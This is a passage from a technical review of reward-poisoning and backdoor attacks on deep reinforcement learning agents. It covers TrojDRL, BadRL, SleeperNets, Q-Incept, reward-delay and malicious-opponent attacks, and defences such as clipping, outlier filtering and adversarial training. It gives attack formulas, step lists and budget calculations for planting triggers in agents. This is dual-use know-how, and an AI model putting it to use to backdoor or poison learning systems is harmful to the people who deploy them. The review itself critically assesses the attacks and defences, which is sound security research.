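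Xu and Singh also show how the mismatch changed during training on two other tasks, MountainCar with a double dueling DQN and HalfCheetah with TD3. The mismatch fell gradually for every target, which supports the explanation that the agents were learning slowly. For the medium and expert targets, it also fell somewhat without an attack. Xu and Singh suggest that this is because good policies resemble one another, so an agent that learns from the true rewards also moves towards these targets.

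Exploration also keeps the average mismatch above zero. A DQN agent on Acrobot has three actions, so a random choice misses the target two times in three. An average of 0.02 over the whole of training means the agent chose at random on at most 3% of steps, so it must have adopted the random target policy very quickly.

One likely reason random targets are easier to adopt is that they may be simpler. If "randomly generated" means a network with untrained weights, its output may change little from one state to the next, which makes it almost as easy to copy as a constant action. By contrast, an expert policy on Hopper has to change its torques precisely as the robot lands and takes off.

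The second reason is that bad policies keep the agent in fewer states. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls. In 600,000 steps, an agent that falls after 50 would repeat the same short opening 12,000 times, while one that stays up for the full 1,000 steps would complete only 600 episodes and have to learn the right action in many more situations. Xu and Singh's experiments don't separate the two reasons. An attacker who wants competent behaviour with one harmful detail would face both difficulties, so the expert rows are a better guide to that kind of attack than the random ones.

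### When the penalty is too small

Xu and Singh also varied the size of the penalty on MountainCar and HalfCheetah. The mismatch was low when the penalty was large enough, and rose only slightly when the penalty was reduced somewhat. With some targets, however, very small penalties left the mismatch about as high as it was without an attack. Xu and Singh conclude that the target was no longer optimal in those cases, and they compare this with the thresholds that Zhang and colleagues found for tabular learners.

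A rough calculation for MountainCar shows where such a threshold might lie. The agent gets −1 per step until the car reaches the top, for at most 200 steps. A random target policy that never reaches the top earns −200, while the expert policy earns −101. If the expert's actions differ from the target's on two-thirds of its 101 steps, the penalty for each differing action must exceed 99/67, or about 1.5, for the target to score higher than the expert. Another policy might reach the top with fewer differing actions, which would raise the threshold. Xu and Singh used penalties of 3 and 5 in their other tests on this task.

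A small penalty could also fail even if it makes the target policy optimal, because the margin may be too narrow for the agent to find the policy before training ends. To check, one could score the trained agent and the target policy on the altered rewards. If the agent scores higher, the target is not optimal, and if the target scores higher, the agent has failed to learn it.

A larger penalty does not always increase the total change an attacker makes to the rewards, because the average change per step is the penalty times the mismatch. Raising the penalty from 2 to 4 doubles the average change if the mismatch stays the same, but halves it if the mismatch falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Xu and Singh found no steady relationship between the penalty and the total change. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold therefore has some reason to choose a large penalty, if nobody is watching for extreme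 rewards.

### After the attacker's budget runs out

In a second set of tests, the attacker had to stop once the total perturbation S reached a fixed limit. On MountainCar, training lasted 240,000 steps, the penalty was 3 and the highest limit was an average of 0.3 per step, enough for 24,000 penalties. An agent that kept choosing actions at random would reach that limit in 36,000 steps, or 15% of training. On HalfCheetah, with a penalty of 50 and a highest limit of 7.5 per step over 600,000 steps, an agent that stayed at a mismatch of 0.5 would reach the limit in 180,000 steps. An agent that learns quickly takes longer to reach the limit, because target actions add nothing to S.

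The average mismatch stayed low unless the limit was very small, even when the attacker reached the limit before training ended. Xu and Singh attribute this to the agent rarely retrying actions it has learned to avoid. In the training curves for the highest limits, the mismatch rose slowly towards the end, if at all, and never returned to the level of an unattacked agent. Under the greedy and neighbourhood attacks, the mismatch sometimes exceeded that level.

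These curves are good evidence that the behaviour can continue for a while after the attack ends, but three features of the tests may have helped it persist.

Both learners were off-policy, so they could keep training on penalised transitions in their replay buffers after the attacker had stopped. With TD3's common buffer size of a million transitions, the HalfCheetah agent would have kept every false reward until training ended. An on-policy learner such as PPO has no such buffer and might recover faster. In Xu and Singh's only test with PPO, however, the attacker could poison every update, so the test could not measure recovery.

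MountainCar's true reward also gives an agent little incentive to change its behaviour. Every step earns −1 until the car reaches the top, so an agent that has learned a random target policy finds out that other actions are better only if it happens to get there. HalfCheetah rewards forward speed at every step, so an agent that keeps following the target policy there is stronger evidence that the attack has a lasting effect.

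Persistence after the attack is more impressive when the target is a random policy than when it is an expert one. The true rewards discourage a random policy but continue to support an expert policy, so an agent has no strong reason to abandon the latter. In every case, the measurements stop when training does, so they do not show whether the behaviour would last another million steps on clean rewards.

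### The two attacks on the same task

Xu and Singh compared the adaptive target attack with VA2C-P on Swimmer, running both in Sun and colleagues' code, which supported only constant-action targets. The attacker could poison every update, with a poison power of ε = 0.5. The adaptive target attack used a penalty of 1 and skipped any change that would exceed ε.

The adaptive target attack and VA2C-P had similar effects on the agent's actions, but the adaptive target attack ran about 50 times faster because it does not simulate the learner's updates. Xu and Singh acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because VA2C-P had white-box access to the learner and they designed their own attack for different limits.

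Those limits were not very restrictive. Swimmer has two torques, and if the target is full torque on both, an agent acting uniformly at random has a root-mean-square distance of 0.58 from it. The attack could therefore penalise about three-quarters of a rollout before it reached ε, and every step once the agent had moved a little closer to the target.

The budget may also have been large compared with the true rewards. For example, if an unpoisoned agent earned 30 over 1,000 steps, its average reward would be 0.03 per step, and a root-mean-square change of 0.5 would be about 17 times that. Both attacks could then outweigh the true reward, and a simple rule could easily do as well as a computationally intensive search. The search might have a larger advantage with a smaller ε or with only a few poisoned updates, which are the conditions VA2C-P was built for. Still, the result shows that an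 attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the learner when the budget is large and the target is simple.

### Independent evidence

No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments on ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents. The adaptive target attack and Xu and colleagues' earlier untargeted attacks both come from the same group at the University of Illinois. The attacked agents have so far used standard algorithms with no defence against false rewards, and Sun and colleagues' policy networks were small.

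Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues come closest to providing outside confirmation, having implemented the adaptive target attack as a baseline. But the success rates they report are for their own white-box attack on learners that use linear features.

Their targets were more interesting than a constant action. They obtained them by training agents on modified rewards, which on MountainCar favoured climbing the opposite hill. But the criteria for success vary in strictness:

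- HalfCheetah's average speed has to be negative, so a robot that slides slowly backwards counts.
- MountainCar's average position has to be to the left of its start. An ordinary agent also swings left to gain speed, so it might sometimes pass without an attack.
- Pendulum's average angle has to be within 5 degrees of 90. In Gymnasium's standard version, gravity exerts a torque of 5 on a horizontal rod and the motor can supply at most 2, so no policy could hold it there. The researchers may have used a version with a stronger motor, or the rod may have averaged 90 degrees while moving.

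The same experiments more clearly support the idea that a successful attack needs smaller reward changes as the agent learns. The researchers fitted a straight line to the cumulative reward changes at the start of training and checked whether the later total stayed below it. It did in every attackable case, but in the cases classed as robust, it did not 92% to 95% of the time on the three control tasks. The check is lenient, since an agent that moved halfway to the target policy and then stopped improving would also pass, but the difference between the two groups is large.

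## Target behaviour in Atari games, with and without triggers

Most targeted attacks on Atari agents are backdoors. A backdoor is a partial target policy that covers only observations containing the trigger, and it nearly always prescribes the same action for all of them. The attacker barely interferes with ordinary play, so the agent still learns the game and its return stays high. The agent also has much less to learn than Xu and Singh's robots, since it only has to detect a patch of pixels and take one action. Success rates near 100% are common for backdoors, but they are weak evidence that an attacker could replace an agent's entire policy.

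### Rewards that arrive late

Without a trigger, the attacker has to overcome the game's own rewards in ordinary play. Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an attacker that never changes the value of a reward, only when it arrives. Their example is a robot or car that computes its rewards from sensor data, where an attacker that controls the software's task scheduler can delay those computations. The attacker stores recent rewards for up to eight steps, and at each step passes on one of them in place of the true reward. The attack is white-box because the attacker can read the learner's Q-network.

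The attacked agents were double DQN agents with a dueling architecture, learning Pong and Breakout. The untargeted attack reduced their scores to near −21 in Pong, the worst possible, and near 0 in Breakout. Releasing stored rewards at random did about as much damage, as did delaying every reward by exactly eight steps, so the attack did not need a sophisticated strategy. Doubling the longest delay to 16 steps did very little extra damage.

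The constant delay is striking because it changes so few rewards. In a game of Pong that ends 21–0, it moves 21 rewards to later steps, so it alters at most 42 steps. The order of the rewards and their total stay nearly the same. The delay probably does damage because DQN learns from single transitions. Eight steps after a point, the ball has gone and the screen may look much the same whether the agent won or lost the point, so the network has trouble connecting the late reward to the move that earned it.

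Sarkar and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard, timestamps that stop rewards from arriving out of order. The attacker could then only delay or drop rewards, but Pong agents still scored about −20.

In the targeted version, the attacker wanted the agent to stay still in every state where an unattacked agent would move. The success rate therefore counts only states in which the attack has to change something. The researchers tried two ways of choosing rewards from the store:

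- A second DQN makes the choice. It earns +1 when the learner's predicted update brings the learner's policy closer to the target, and −1 when the update does not.
- A fixed rule gives the learner the highest stored reward if it prefers the target action in a target state, the lowest if it does not, and a random one in all other states.

Both attacks produced the target action much more often than random or constant delays did, and the learned attacker's success rate rose during training. The paper gives the rates only as plots. They should also be compared with chance, since two of Breakout's four actions, doing nothing and firing, leave the paddle where it is. If both count as staying still, an agent that acts at random produces the target action half the time.

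The attacker's main handicap is probably that most rewards in these games are zero. When the store holds only zeros, the attacker has nothing to reward or punish the agent with. The target behaviour is also conspicuous, because an agent that stands still whenever it should move will lose, and anyone who looks at the score will notice.

### A fixed reward for a patch of pixels

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they describe as the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents. They attacked a parallel advantage actor-critic learner on six games: Breakout, Pong, Q*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. The trigger is a 3 × 3 patch of a single shade in the top left corner of the latest frame. At regular intervals during training, the attacker adds the patch and sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and to −1 if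 it does not. A stronger version also overrides the agent's action, forcing the target action on half of the poisoned steps and some other action on the rest.

The penalties matter because the learner has a critic. If the attacker gave a reward of +1 for every action in a poisoned frame, the critic would learn to predict an extra 1 whenever the patch appears, and no action would have an advantage over the others. With equal numbers of +1 and −1 rewards, the average is 0, so, ignoring later rewards, the target action has an advantage of +1 and every other action has an advantage of −1.

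The attacker poisoned as few as 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%. The trained agents then took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, Kiourti and colleagues measured how many frames an agent survived before it lost a life:

| Agent | Patch on every frame | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 723 | 613 |
| Attacked, actions overridden | 24 | 660 |
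| Attacked, only frames and rewards changed | 26 | 621 |

The standard deviations without the patch are all above 360 frames, so the differences in the last column mean little. The two versions of the attack were about equally effective, which suggests that an attacker with this budget gains little by overriding the agent's actions. For the other five games, the evidence that the attack preserved normal play without the patch is a set of training curves.

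Kiourti and colleagues normalise rewards to the range −1 to 1 and consider these rewards inconspicuous because they fall within it. But true rewards in Breakout are never negative, so a reward of −1 would fail the range check described earlier.

### Poisoning only the frames that matter

TrojDRL adds its trigger at regular intervals, whatever is happening in the game. Many of those frames are wasted, since it hardly matters what a Breakout agent does while the ball is far away. Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, rank frames by how much the target action a† would cost the agent there:

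attack value(s) = Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a†),

where Q* and π* are the Q function and policy of an agent that plays optimally. The attacker estimates both in advance on a simulator of the game. During training, it poisons a frame only if its attack value is in the top few per cent of those seen so far. BadRL also replaces the hand-drawn patch with an optimised pattern, chosen so that the training gradients from poisoned frames share as much information as possible with those from clean ones. The idea is that ordinary training then reinforces the backdoor instead of gradually erasing it. Like the stronger version of TrojDRL, the main version of BadRL overrides the agent's actions.

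Cui and colleagues poisoned only two or three of every 100,000 training steps, about a tenth of TrojDRL's original budget, and ran TrojDRL for comparison. The last two columns give the score without the trigger as a share of an unattacked agent's score.

| Game | Steps poisoned | Target action, BadRL | Target action, TrojDRL | Score kept, BadRL | Score kept, TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.003% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 98.7% |
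| Breakout | 0.003% | 100% | 26.8% | 100% | 94.9% |
| Q*bert | 0.002% | 100% | 35.3% | 93.9% | 78.0% |
| Space Invaders | 0.002% | 100% | 15.9% | 99.2% | 95.5% |

Choosing which frames show the trigger also helps the attacker after training. In Breakout, the agent's score fell by 85% when the attacker showed it the trigger on fewer than 0.5% of frames.

BadRL chooses both its frames and its trigger differently from TrojDRL, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. Cui and colleagues report that the attack is less successful when the attacker cannot override actions. Overriding therefore matters more here than in TrojDRL's own tests, perhaps because a tenth of the budget leaves too few frames in which the agent tries the target action on its own.

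### Why a fixed reward can fail

BadRL and TrojDRL both use fixed rewards, with one positive value for the target action and its negative for any other action. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) prove in *SleeperNets* that no fixed value works in every environment. A two-state version of the earlier example, in which the target action ends the episode, shows why. The attacker adds the trigger in the first state, Start. The target action there earns no reward, while the other action leads to the second state, Survive, whose rewards are worth 99 with γ = 0.99.

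Suppose the attacker gives a reward of +5 for the target action and −5 for the other. The target action is then worth 5 and the other is worth −5 + 99 = 94, so a competent learner ignores the trigger. A fixed reward above 49.5 would be large enough here, but it would fail if the reward in Survive were higher or γ were closer to 1.

The solution in SleeperNets is to subtract the value of whatever comes next. When the trigger is present, the reward becomes

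r′ = 1[a = a†] − γV(s′),

where the first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and V(s′) is the learner's expected return from the next state.

| Action in Start, trigger present | Later rewards | Fixed reward | Total | Value-dependent reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: end the episode | 0 | +5 | 5 | +1 | 1 |
| Other: go to Survive | 99 | −5 | 94 | −99 | 0 |

The later rewards cancel out, so the target action is always worth 1 and every other action 0, however good or bad the consequences.

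Fixed rewards can also distort ordinary play. If two routes lead to the same reward R and one is a step longer, the extra step reduces the agent's return by about 1% of R at γ = 0.99. But if the attacker poisons 0.5% of steps and gives a reward of 40 for the target action, each extra step also adds 0.2 on average. The longer route is then better unless R is above 20, so the agent learns to take longer than necessary even when it sees no trigger.

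To prevent this, SleeperNets also corrects the reward just before each poisoned step. It adds γ times the difference between the value of the clean state and the value of the same state with the trigger, so that arriving at either state is worth the same. Rathbun and colleagues prove that every policy then has the same value in clean states as it has in the true environment. The optimal policies in the altered environment are those that always take the target action when the trigger is present and otherwise play optimally.

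This guarantee holds in the limit, assuming that the learner finds an optimal policy and that the attacker knows the learner's values exactly. In practice, the attacker waits for the episode to finish and estimates V(s′) by adding up the discounted rewards that followed. Like VA2C-P, SleeperNets therefore has to hold back a batch of experience before the learner trains on it.

### Where the value term made a difference

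Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on PPO agents in six environments, two of them Atari games, with three runs each. They compared it with TrojDRL without overridden actions and with BadRL using a hand-drawn trigger. The numbers are how often the agent took the target action when the trigger was present, with each attack at its best settings.

| Environment | Largest share of steps poisoned | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
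|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |

On the two Atari games, TrojDRL's fixed rewards were nearly enough to produce the target behaviour. The two attacks also had similar returns without the trigger. Agents under SleeperNets kept all of their normal return on both games, while agents under TrojDRL kept 98% on Breakout and all of it on Q*bert. SleeperNets did better on the driving tasks. On Car Racing, its agents also kept 97% of their normal return, compared with only 27% for TrojDRL's.

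An experiment in the paper's appendix tests the value term directly by changing only its weight in SleeperNets. This is a better test than comparing whole attacks, because SleeperNets also sees complete episodes before it acts. On Breakout, setting the weight to zero made no difference. On Q*bert, it lowered the average success rate to 76% with the smaller of two reward settings and had no effect with the larger. On Car Racing, success fell from at least 97% to about 23%. The theory therefore describes a real weakness of fixed rewards, but that weakness hardly shows in Atari games, or at least in these two.

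In these tests, BadRL reached only 47% on Q*bert with a hand-drawn trigger, despite a budget more than ten times as large as in its own paper. The optimised trigger therefore probably contributed a great deal to its original 100%. Cui and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker does not know the learning algorithm, but Rathbun and colleagues point out that optimising the trigger requires gradients from the learner's policy network. BadRL also poisons only the most damaging frames, and on Highway Merge few states had a high enough attack value, so it rarely poisoned anything and the agent hardly learned the backdoor.

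SleeperNets can also pause poisoning while its success rate is 100% and resume if the rate drops. On Breakout, this reduced the share of poisoned steps to 0.001%.

### Rewards that have to stay within their normal range

A reward of −99 would fail a range check. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that their altered rewards can grow without limit, and clipping rewards to their normal range defeats the attack in the two-state example. Q-Incept, a later attack by the same three researchers, gets around clipping by also editing the stored actions.

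After each episode, Q-Incept works through the recorded steps as follows:

1. It estimates how much better or worse each action turned out to be than the agent's average choice, using a DQN of its own that it trains on the agent's experience.
2. It picks steps to poison at random, but favours those where the difference is large in either direction, and adds the trigger to their observations.
3. If the action was better than average, it changes the record to show the target action instead.
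4. It sets the reward to the highest value seen so far if the recorded action is the target action, and to the lowest if not.
5. It adjusts the previous reward to compensate, as far as the range allows.

In the two-state example, the agent goes to Survive, but the record lists the target action as the one that took it there. The target action therefore appears to be worth 1 + 99 = 100, and the other action 99. The learner wrongly concludes that the target action, which actually ends the episode, leads to a long episode with high reward. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this attack, the target action is always optimal when the trigger is present, and the best policy for clean states does not change.

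The table shows how often PPO agents took the target action on the four Atari games under each of the three attacks. The attacks kept every altered reward within the range seen so far, and the figures are averages over five training runs.

| Game and target action | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert, move right | 0.1% | 100% | 20.0% | 15.4% |
| | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
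| Frogger, move down | 0.1% | 89.5% | 45.9% | 44.0% |
| | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman, do nothing | 0.1% | 60.1% | 42.7% | 48.9% |
| | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout, do nothing | 0.05% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

The limit on rewards made the earlier attacks much less effective. SleeperNets had reached 100% on Q*bert with a budget of 0.03%, but under the limit it reached 56% with ten times that budget. On Frogger and Pacman, both earlier attacks did worse when they poisoned more steps. The two-state example suggests that this happens because, when the attacker cannot make the target action worthwhile, each additional poisoned step gives the learner more evidence that the action is a mistake, with or without the trigger.

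Q-Incept was not fully reliable at the lower budgets. Its 60% result on Pacman has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, so the attack probably worked in some runs and failed in others. At the higher budgets, its agents scored slightly higher without the trigger than the other attacks' agents on Q*bert, Frogger and Breakout, but lower on Pacman, with 583 compared with 666 for SleeperNets and 671 for TrojDRL.

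Every attack succeeded in Breakout, but Breakout is an easy test. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that it is easy because a player can often stop for several steps without consequence, whereas moving down at the wrong moment in Frogger can end the attempt. The delayed-reward attack, TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets were all tested on Breakout, among other games, and their success there is weak evidence of their effectiveness.

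The clearest evidence that the attack's success depends on edited actions comes from outside Atari. On CAGE-2, a simulated task of defending a computer network, Q-Incept induced the target action 93% of the time. With only step 3 removed, its success rate stayed below 5%.

### Backdoors through the reward channel alone

All of these backdoor attacks change observations as well as rewards, because the patch would never appear in training unless the attacker put it there. An attacker who can change only the rewards needs a trigger that the agent would encounter in training anyway.

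In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) use rare postures as triggers. They tested control tasks, not Atari games. In Walker2D, for instance, the trigger is the robot's head leaning back more than 34 degrees, which seldom happens when the robot is well trained. During training, the attacker changes only the rewards of stored transitions, without knowing the learning algorithm. After training, the attacker sets off the backdoor by falsifying the angle in the robot's observation.

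The attacker looks for the smallest reward changes that make the target policy optimal. One network is trained to output these changes and another to estimate the Q-values that would result. The second network is penalised whenever a target action's Q-value does not exceed those of the other actions by a set margin, and the first then outputs the reward changes needed to produce those Q-values. The target policy copies a normally trained agent in ordinary states and takes a disastrous action in triggered ones, so the attacker has to train a normal agent first.

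A DQN agent learned CartPole, and PPO agents learned the two robot tasks. Each row shows the setting with the best trade-off the paper highlights. Results are averaged over five runs, with unattacked agents' returns in brackets.

| Task | Margin | Return with trigger | Return without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4.0 | 136 (464) | 468 (471) |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 610 (3,449) | 3,410 (3,486) |
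| Walker2D | 0.25 | 962 (3,350) | 3,378 (3,541) |

Other margins worked less well. On CartPole, a margin of 0.01 lowered the triggered return by only 5%, and on both robots some margins reduced the agent's ordinary return by more than 20%. An attacker with a single run would have to guess a good margin.

In a separate CartPole test, three simpler attacks planted equally effective backdoors. One of them, adapted from Xu and Singh's neighbourhood attack, applied a fixed penalty to non-target actions. The new method's reward changes were much smaller than this attack's in triggered states (1.64 against 4.00 on the paper's scale), but only slightly smaller over all states (1.58 against 1.75). Most of the reduction in triggered states came from spreading the changes over ordinary states, which helps against a defender who knows which states to check, but much less against one who checks every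 reward.

### An opponent that loses on purpose

An attacker may not need to write to the reward channel. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits the common practice of downloading a trained agent as an opponent for a new one. The downloaded opponent contains the attack and influences the learner only by playing the game. The victim agents learned two-player versions of Pong, Boxing and Surround, a game in which each player tries to trap the other.

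Most of the time the opponent plays to win. Occasionally it gives the trigger by standing still for four steps, then infers the victim's next moves from changes on the screen. If the victim responds with the target sequence (in Pong, doing nothing for four steps), the opponent loses on purpose until the victim has gained a set amount of reward. Otherwise, the opponent returns to normal play. Every reward the victim receives is genuine, so neither a range check nor a comparison with the environment's own records would reveal the attack.

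Liu and colleagues set the probability of injecting a trigger at 3% and tested two algorithms with two kinds of network. The convolutional network takes the ten latest frames as input, while the LSTM, a recurrent network, also retains information from earlier frames. The table shows how often a trigger produced the full target sequence.

| Game | PPO, convolutional | PPO, LSTM | DQN, convolutional | DQN, LSTM |
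|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34% | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Boxing | 35% | 91% | 34% | 87% |
| Surround | 67% | 83% | 53% | 84% |

The peak of more than 90% in the paper's abstract comes from one of these twelve combinations, and half of them are below 50%. Comparing the lower figures directly with TrojDRL's understates them, because the victim has to take four correct actions in a row. If the steps were independent, a 34% success rate would mean the victim took the right action 76% of the time. In ordinary play against a normal opponent in Surround, the four-step sequence occurred only 0.7% of the time.

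Memory helps the attack, probably because the victim's reward comes well after the trigger. Close contact between the players also helps. The attack was weakest and least stealthy in Pong, where a player can do well while ignoring the other's actions. In that game, the PPO agent with a convolutional network averaged 15.3 against an opponent that never used the trigger, compared with 18.9 for an agent trained without the attack.

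The abstract also reports that the attack reduces returns by 80%, but that reduction depends on heavy use of the trigger. In Boxing, the PPO agent with an LSTM averaged 82.6 without triggers, 67.9 when the opponent spent 10% of its steps on them, and 13.1 when it spent 30%. The 3% budget may also be larger than it sounds. If it is the chance of starting a trigger at each ordinary step, the four-step triggers and four-step responses would take up about a fifth of play, not counting the time the opponent spends losing.

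The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the reward channel, but still needs to influence rewards. The opponent can teach the victim because it decides, within the rules, when the victim scores. An outsider has no such power in a single-player game like Breakout. Among these Atari attacks, only Foley and colleagues' pixel changes in Seaquest left every reward alone, but that attack required access to the agent's parameters. The malicious opponent attack is limited in practice because the victim has to download and run the attacker's code as well as the opponent's weights. The code is needed because the opponent has to keep a running total of its rewards and switch between ways of playing, which a plain neural network cannot easily do.

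## What makes a deep learner harder to poison

Most of the agents in these experiments learned from every reward without checking it, so a simple precaution might have stopped some of the attacks. How much it would help depends on the environment's true rewards and on whether the attacker expects the precaution.

### Limiting the size of rewards

Clipping replaces any reward outside a chosen range with the nearest value inside it. On CartPole every true reward is +1, so a learner that clips to the true range receives +1 whatever the attacker does, and the adaptive target attack has no effect. In Pong the range has to run from −1 to 1, but most true rewards are 0, so an attacker can still give a reward of −1 for a non-target action at almost any step. Ignoring discounting, 50 such penalties outweigh the 42-point difference between the best and worst possible results.

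The robot tasks fall in between. On Hopper, the adaptive target attack subtracted up to 20 from rewards that averaged 3.6 for an expert. If the learner clipped rewards at zero, a typical reward would fall to zero once the action was 0.18 away from the target, and the penalty would be flat beyond that distance. Flat penalties worked less well than sloped ones in Xu and Singh's tests, so clipping might weaken this attack without stopping it. The attacker could respond with a gentler slope.

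Clipping rewards also stops the backdoor attacks that rely on extreme rewards, but not the later attack by Rathbun and colleagues. Developers who clip rewards should therefore also check the learner's action records.

Clipping rewards to their true range leaves clean rewards unchanged, but the designer has to know that range. Clipping to a narrower range discards information. If a game gives 10 points for one target and 100 for another, and the learner clips both to 1, the agent can't learn from the rewards that the second target is worth more.

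### Discarding outliers

A learner can also reject rewards that look unusual. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, tested this on a SAC agent that controls a radio transmitter and a reflecting surface, with the data rate as its reward. The attacker flips the reward's sign whenever the agent is doing well. The defence has three steps:

1. It takes the mean and standard deviation of the first ten rewards, which it assumes are clean.
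2. It clips each new reward to between −2 and 2.
3. If the result is more than one or two standard deviations from the mean, it discards the whole transition. Otherwise it stores the transition and updates the mean and standard deviation.

The defended agent kept a higher average data rate than the undefended one over ten random seeds, though the paper shows this only as curves. The filter probably accounts for most of this improvement. Genuine rewards should never be negative, because data rates are never negative and the paper's energy penalty should never apply under its own switching rule. The filter's range starts at −2, so it lets many flipped rewards through unchanged. A floor of zero would have been better.

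Sign flipping is also easy to filter, because it turns a reward of 1.5 into −1.5. Multiplying the reward by 0.9 instead gives 1.35, which may look normal. Tashman and Cherkaoui tried this scaling attack, and in one setting it held back learning more than sign flipping did. However, they tested the defence only against sign flipping.

The filter could hurt learning when rewards are clean, and the paper gives no figures for this harm. If rewards followed a normal distribution, a limit of one standard deviation would discard 32% of them, and a limit of two would discard 5%. With the limit of one standard deviation, the accepted rewards would have a standard deviation only 0.54 times the original, so a filter that keeps recalculating its limits from accepted rewards could become narrower each time. The filter may also reject the agent's best discoveries. If recent rewards average 0.5 with a standard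 deviation of 0.1, the filter discards the first reward of 1.0.

*Robust Policy Gradient Against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen, Zhu and Sun, 2021) filters outliers from the samples used to compute the policy gradient. Suppose nine samples each push a parameter by +0.2 and a poisoned one pushes it by −8. Removing the poisoned sample changes the average from −0.62 to +0.2. Filtering works only if poisoned samples are a minority and stand out from the rest. Under the adaptive target attack, an untrained CartPole agent misses the target action about half the time, so about half of its early rewards are false and a filter cannot separate them from the true ones.

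The same 2021 work found that natural policy gradient, the rescaled update described earlier, is somewhat robust without a filter if the false rewards are bounded. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* includes a small test of this on a 5 × 5 grid, where the attacker could change 40% of rewards by at most 1. Natural policy gradient earned 241.7 per episode on clean rewards and 228.1 under the most damaging of four trained attackers, a loss of about 6%.

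A stronger attack than this was probably possible. The attackers targeting natural policy gradient and Q-learning were trained for only 5 rounds, compared with 300 for the others. The attacker trained against Q-learning lowered Q-learning's reward by less than 1%, while one trained against a different agent lowered it by 12%.

### Averaging over several sources

If an attacker can poison only some of the reward sources, averaging across them weakens the attack. *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2023) proposes training an agent in several environments with different dynamics. The agent learns Q-values in each, averages them and takes the action with the highest average. Suppose there are five environments, and pushing right is worth 2 more than pushing left in each. If the attacker changes this gap to −6 in one environment,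 the average gap is still +0.4. At −10, the average becomes −0.4 and the attack succeeds, so a very large change in one environment can still change the agent's choice.

The method also compares the variance of rewards across environments with the variance expected without poison, and raises an alarm if the ratio is too high. This test would not detect an attack that subtracts the same amount in every environment, because the variance would stay the same. Bouhaddi and Adi assume that the attacker cannot poison every reward everywhere, but an attacker who alters reward code shared by all the environments can. The test also needs the expected clean rewards, and a defender who knows those could often check the rewards directly.

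The paper's introduction mentions experimental results, but the paper reports none. The same researchers' *When Rewards Deceive* (2024) again combines several environments with variance-based detection, according to Tashman and Cherkaoui, who rate its computational demands as high. Averaging across environments can also hurt performance when the rewards haven't been poisoned, because an action that is best on average may be wrong in the environment where the agent is deployed.

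Federated training, in which a server averages the agents' networks after each round, gives some experimental evidence about dilution. In *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Etesami and Rathi let one agent poison its own rewards, using the attack with public and private critics described earlier. Each agent made five local updates per round for 200 rounds, and the results are averages over five seeds.

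Training a shared policy with more unpoisoned agents raises the budget an attack needs but does not rule the attack out. With a small budget, one poisoned agent could spoil a policy trained by up to three or four agents, depending on the task. In the CartPole test with vanilla policy gradient, the attack worked with four agents and failed with five. With a budget 100 times larger, one poisoned agent could affect a system of 100 agents.

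Ma and colleagues also tested a server that gives less weight to agents it rates as unreliable. This reduced the damage on CartPole, Hopper and Walker2d but failed on HalfCheetah. One possible reason is that honest agents differ more from one another on a harder task, which would make the poisoned one harder to spot. Such differences could also lead the server to ignore an honest agent that has found a better policy, which would hurt training even without an attack. The paper does not measure this effect.

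### Training against a simulated attacker

A designer can train an agent to cope with false rewards instead of removing them. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* does this with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. The transformer first trains on many related tasks. On a new task, its parameters stay fixed, and it chooses actions based on a record of its recent actions and rewards. False rewards in that record can mislead it.

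The defence trains a transformer on 200 tasks in parallel, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to lower the agent's true return, while the transformer learns to predict the best action from the poisoned records. The table compares the defence with an ordinary transformer on the 5 × 5 grid, and with PPO on Miniworld, where the agent receives small images and must find the correct one of four coloured boxes. The attackers altered 40% of rewards, and the last column shows the lowest average under any trained attacker.

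| Task and agent | Reward per episode, clean | Reward per episode, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, ordinary transformer | 306.8 ± 7.1 | 143.5 ± 11.0 |
| Grid, adversarially trained | 267.4 ± 15.1 | 239.1 ± 8.8 |
| Miniworld, PPO | 123.5 ± 8.1 | 83.5 ± 7.4 |
| Miniworld, adversarially trained | 112.7 ± 23.9 | 104.8 ± 16.0 |

On the grid, adversarial training cut the loss under attack from 53% to 11%, but reduced performance on clean rewards by 13%. On Miniworld, PPO lost 32% under attack and the adversarially trained transformer lost 7%. None of those attackers had trained against PPO, so one that had might have done more damage. The comparison also favours the transformer, which had learned from the correct actions on many similar tasks, while PPO had to learn each task from scratch in 100 episodes. An ordinary PPO user doesn't have those correct actions, so can't simply add this defence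 to PPO.

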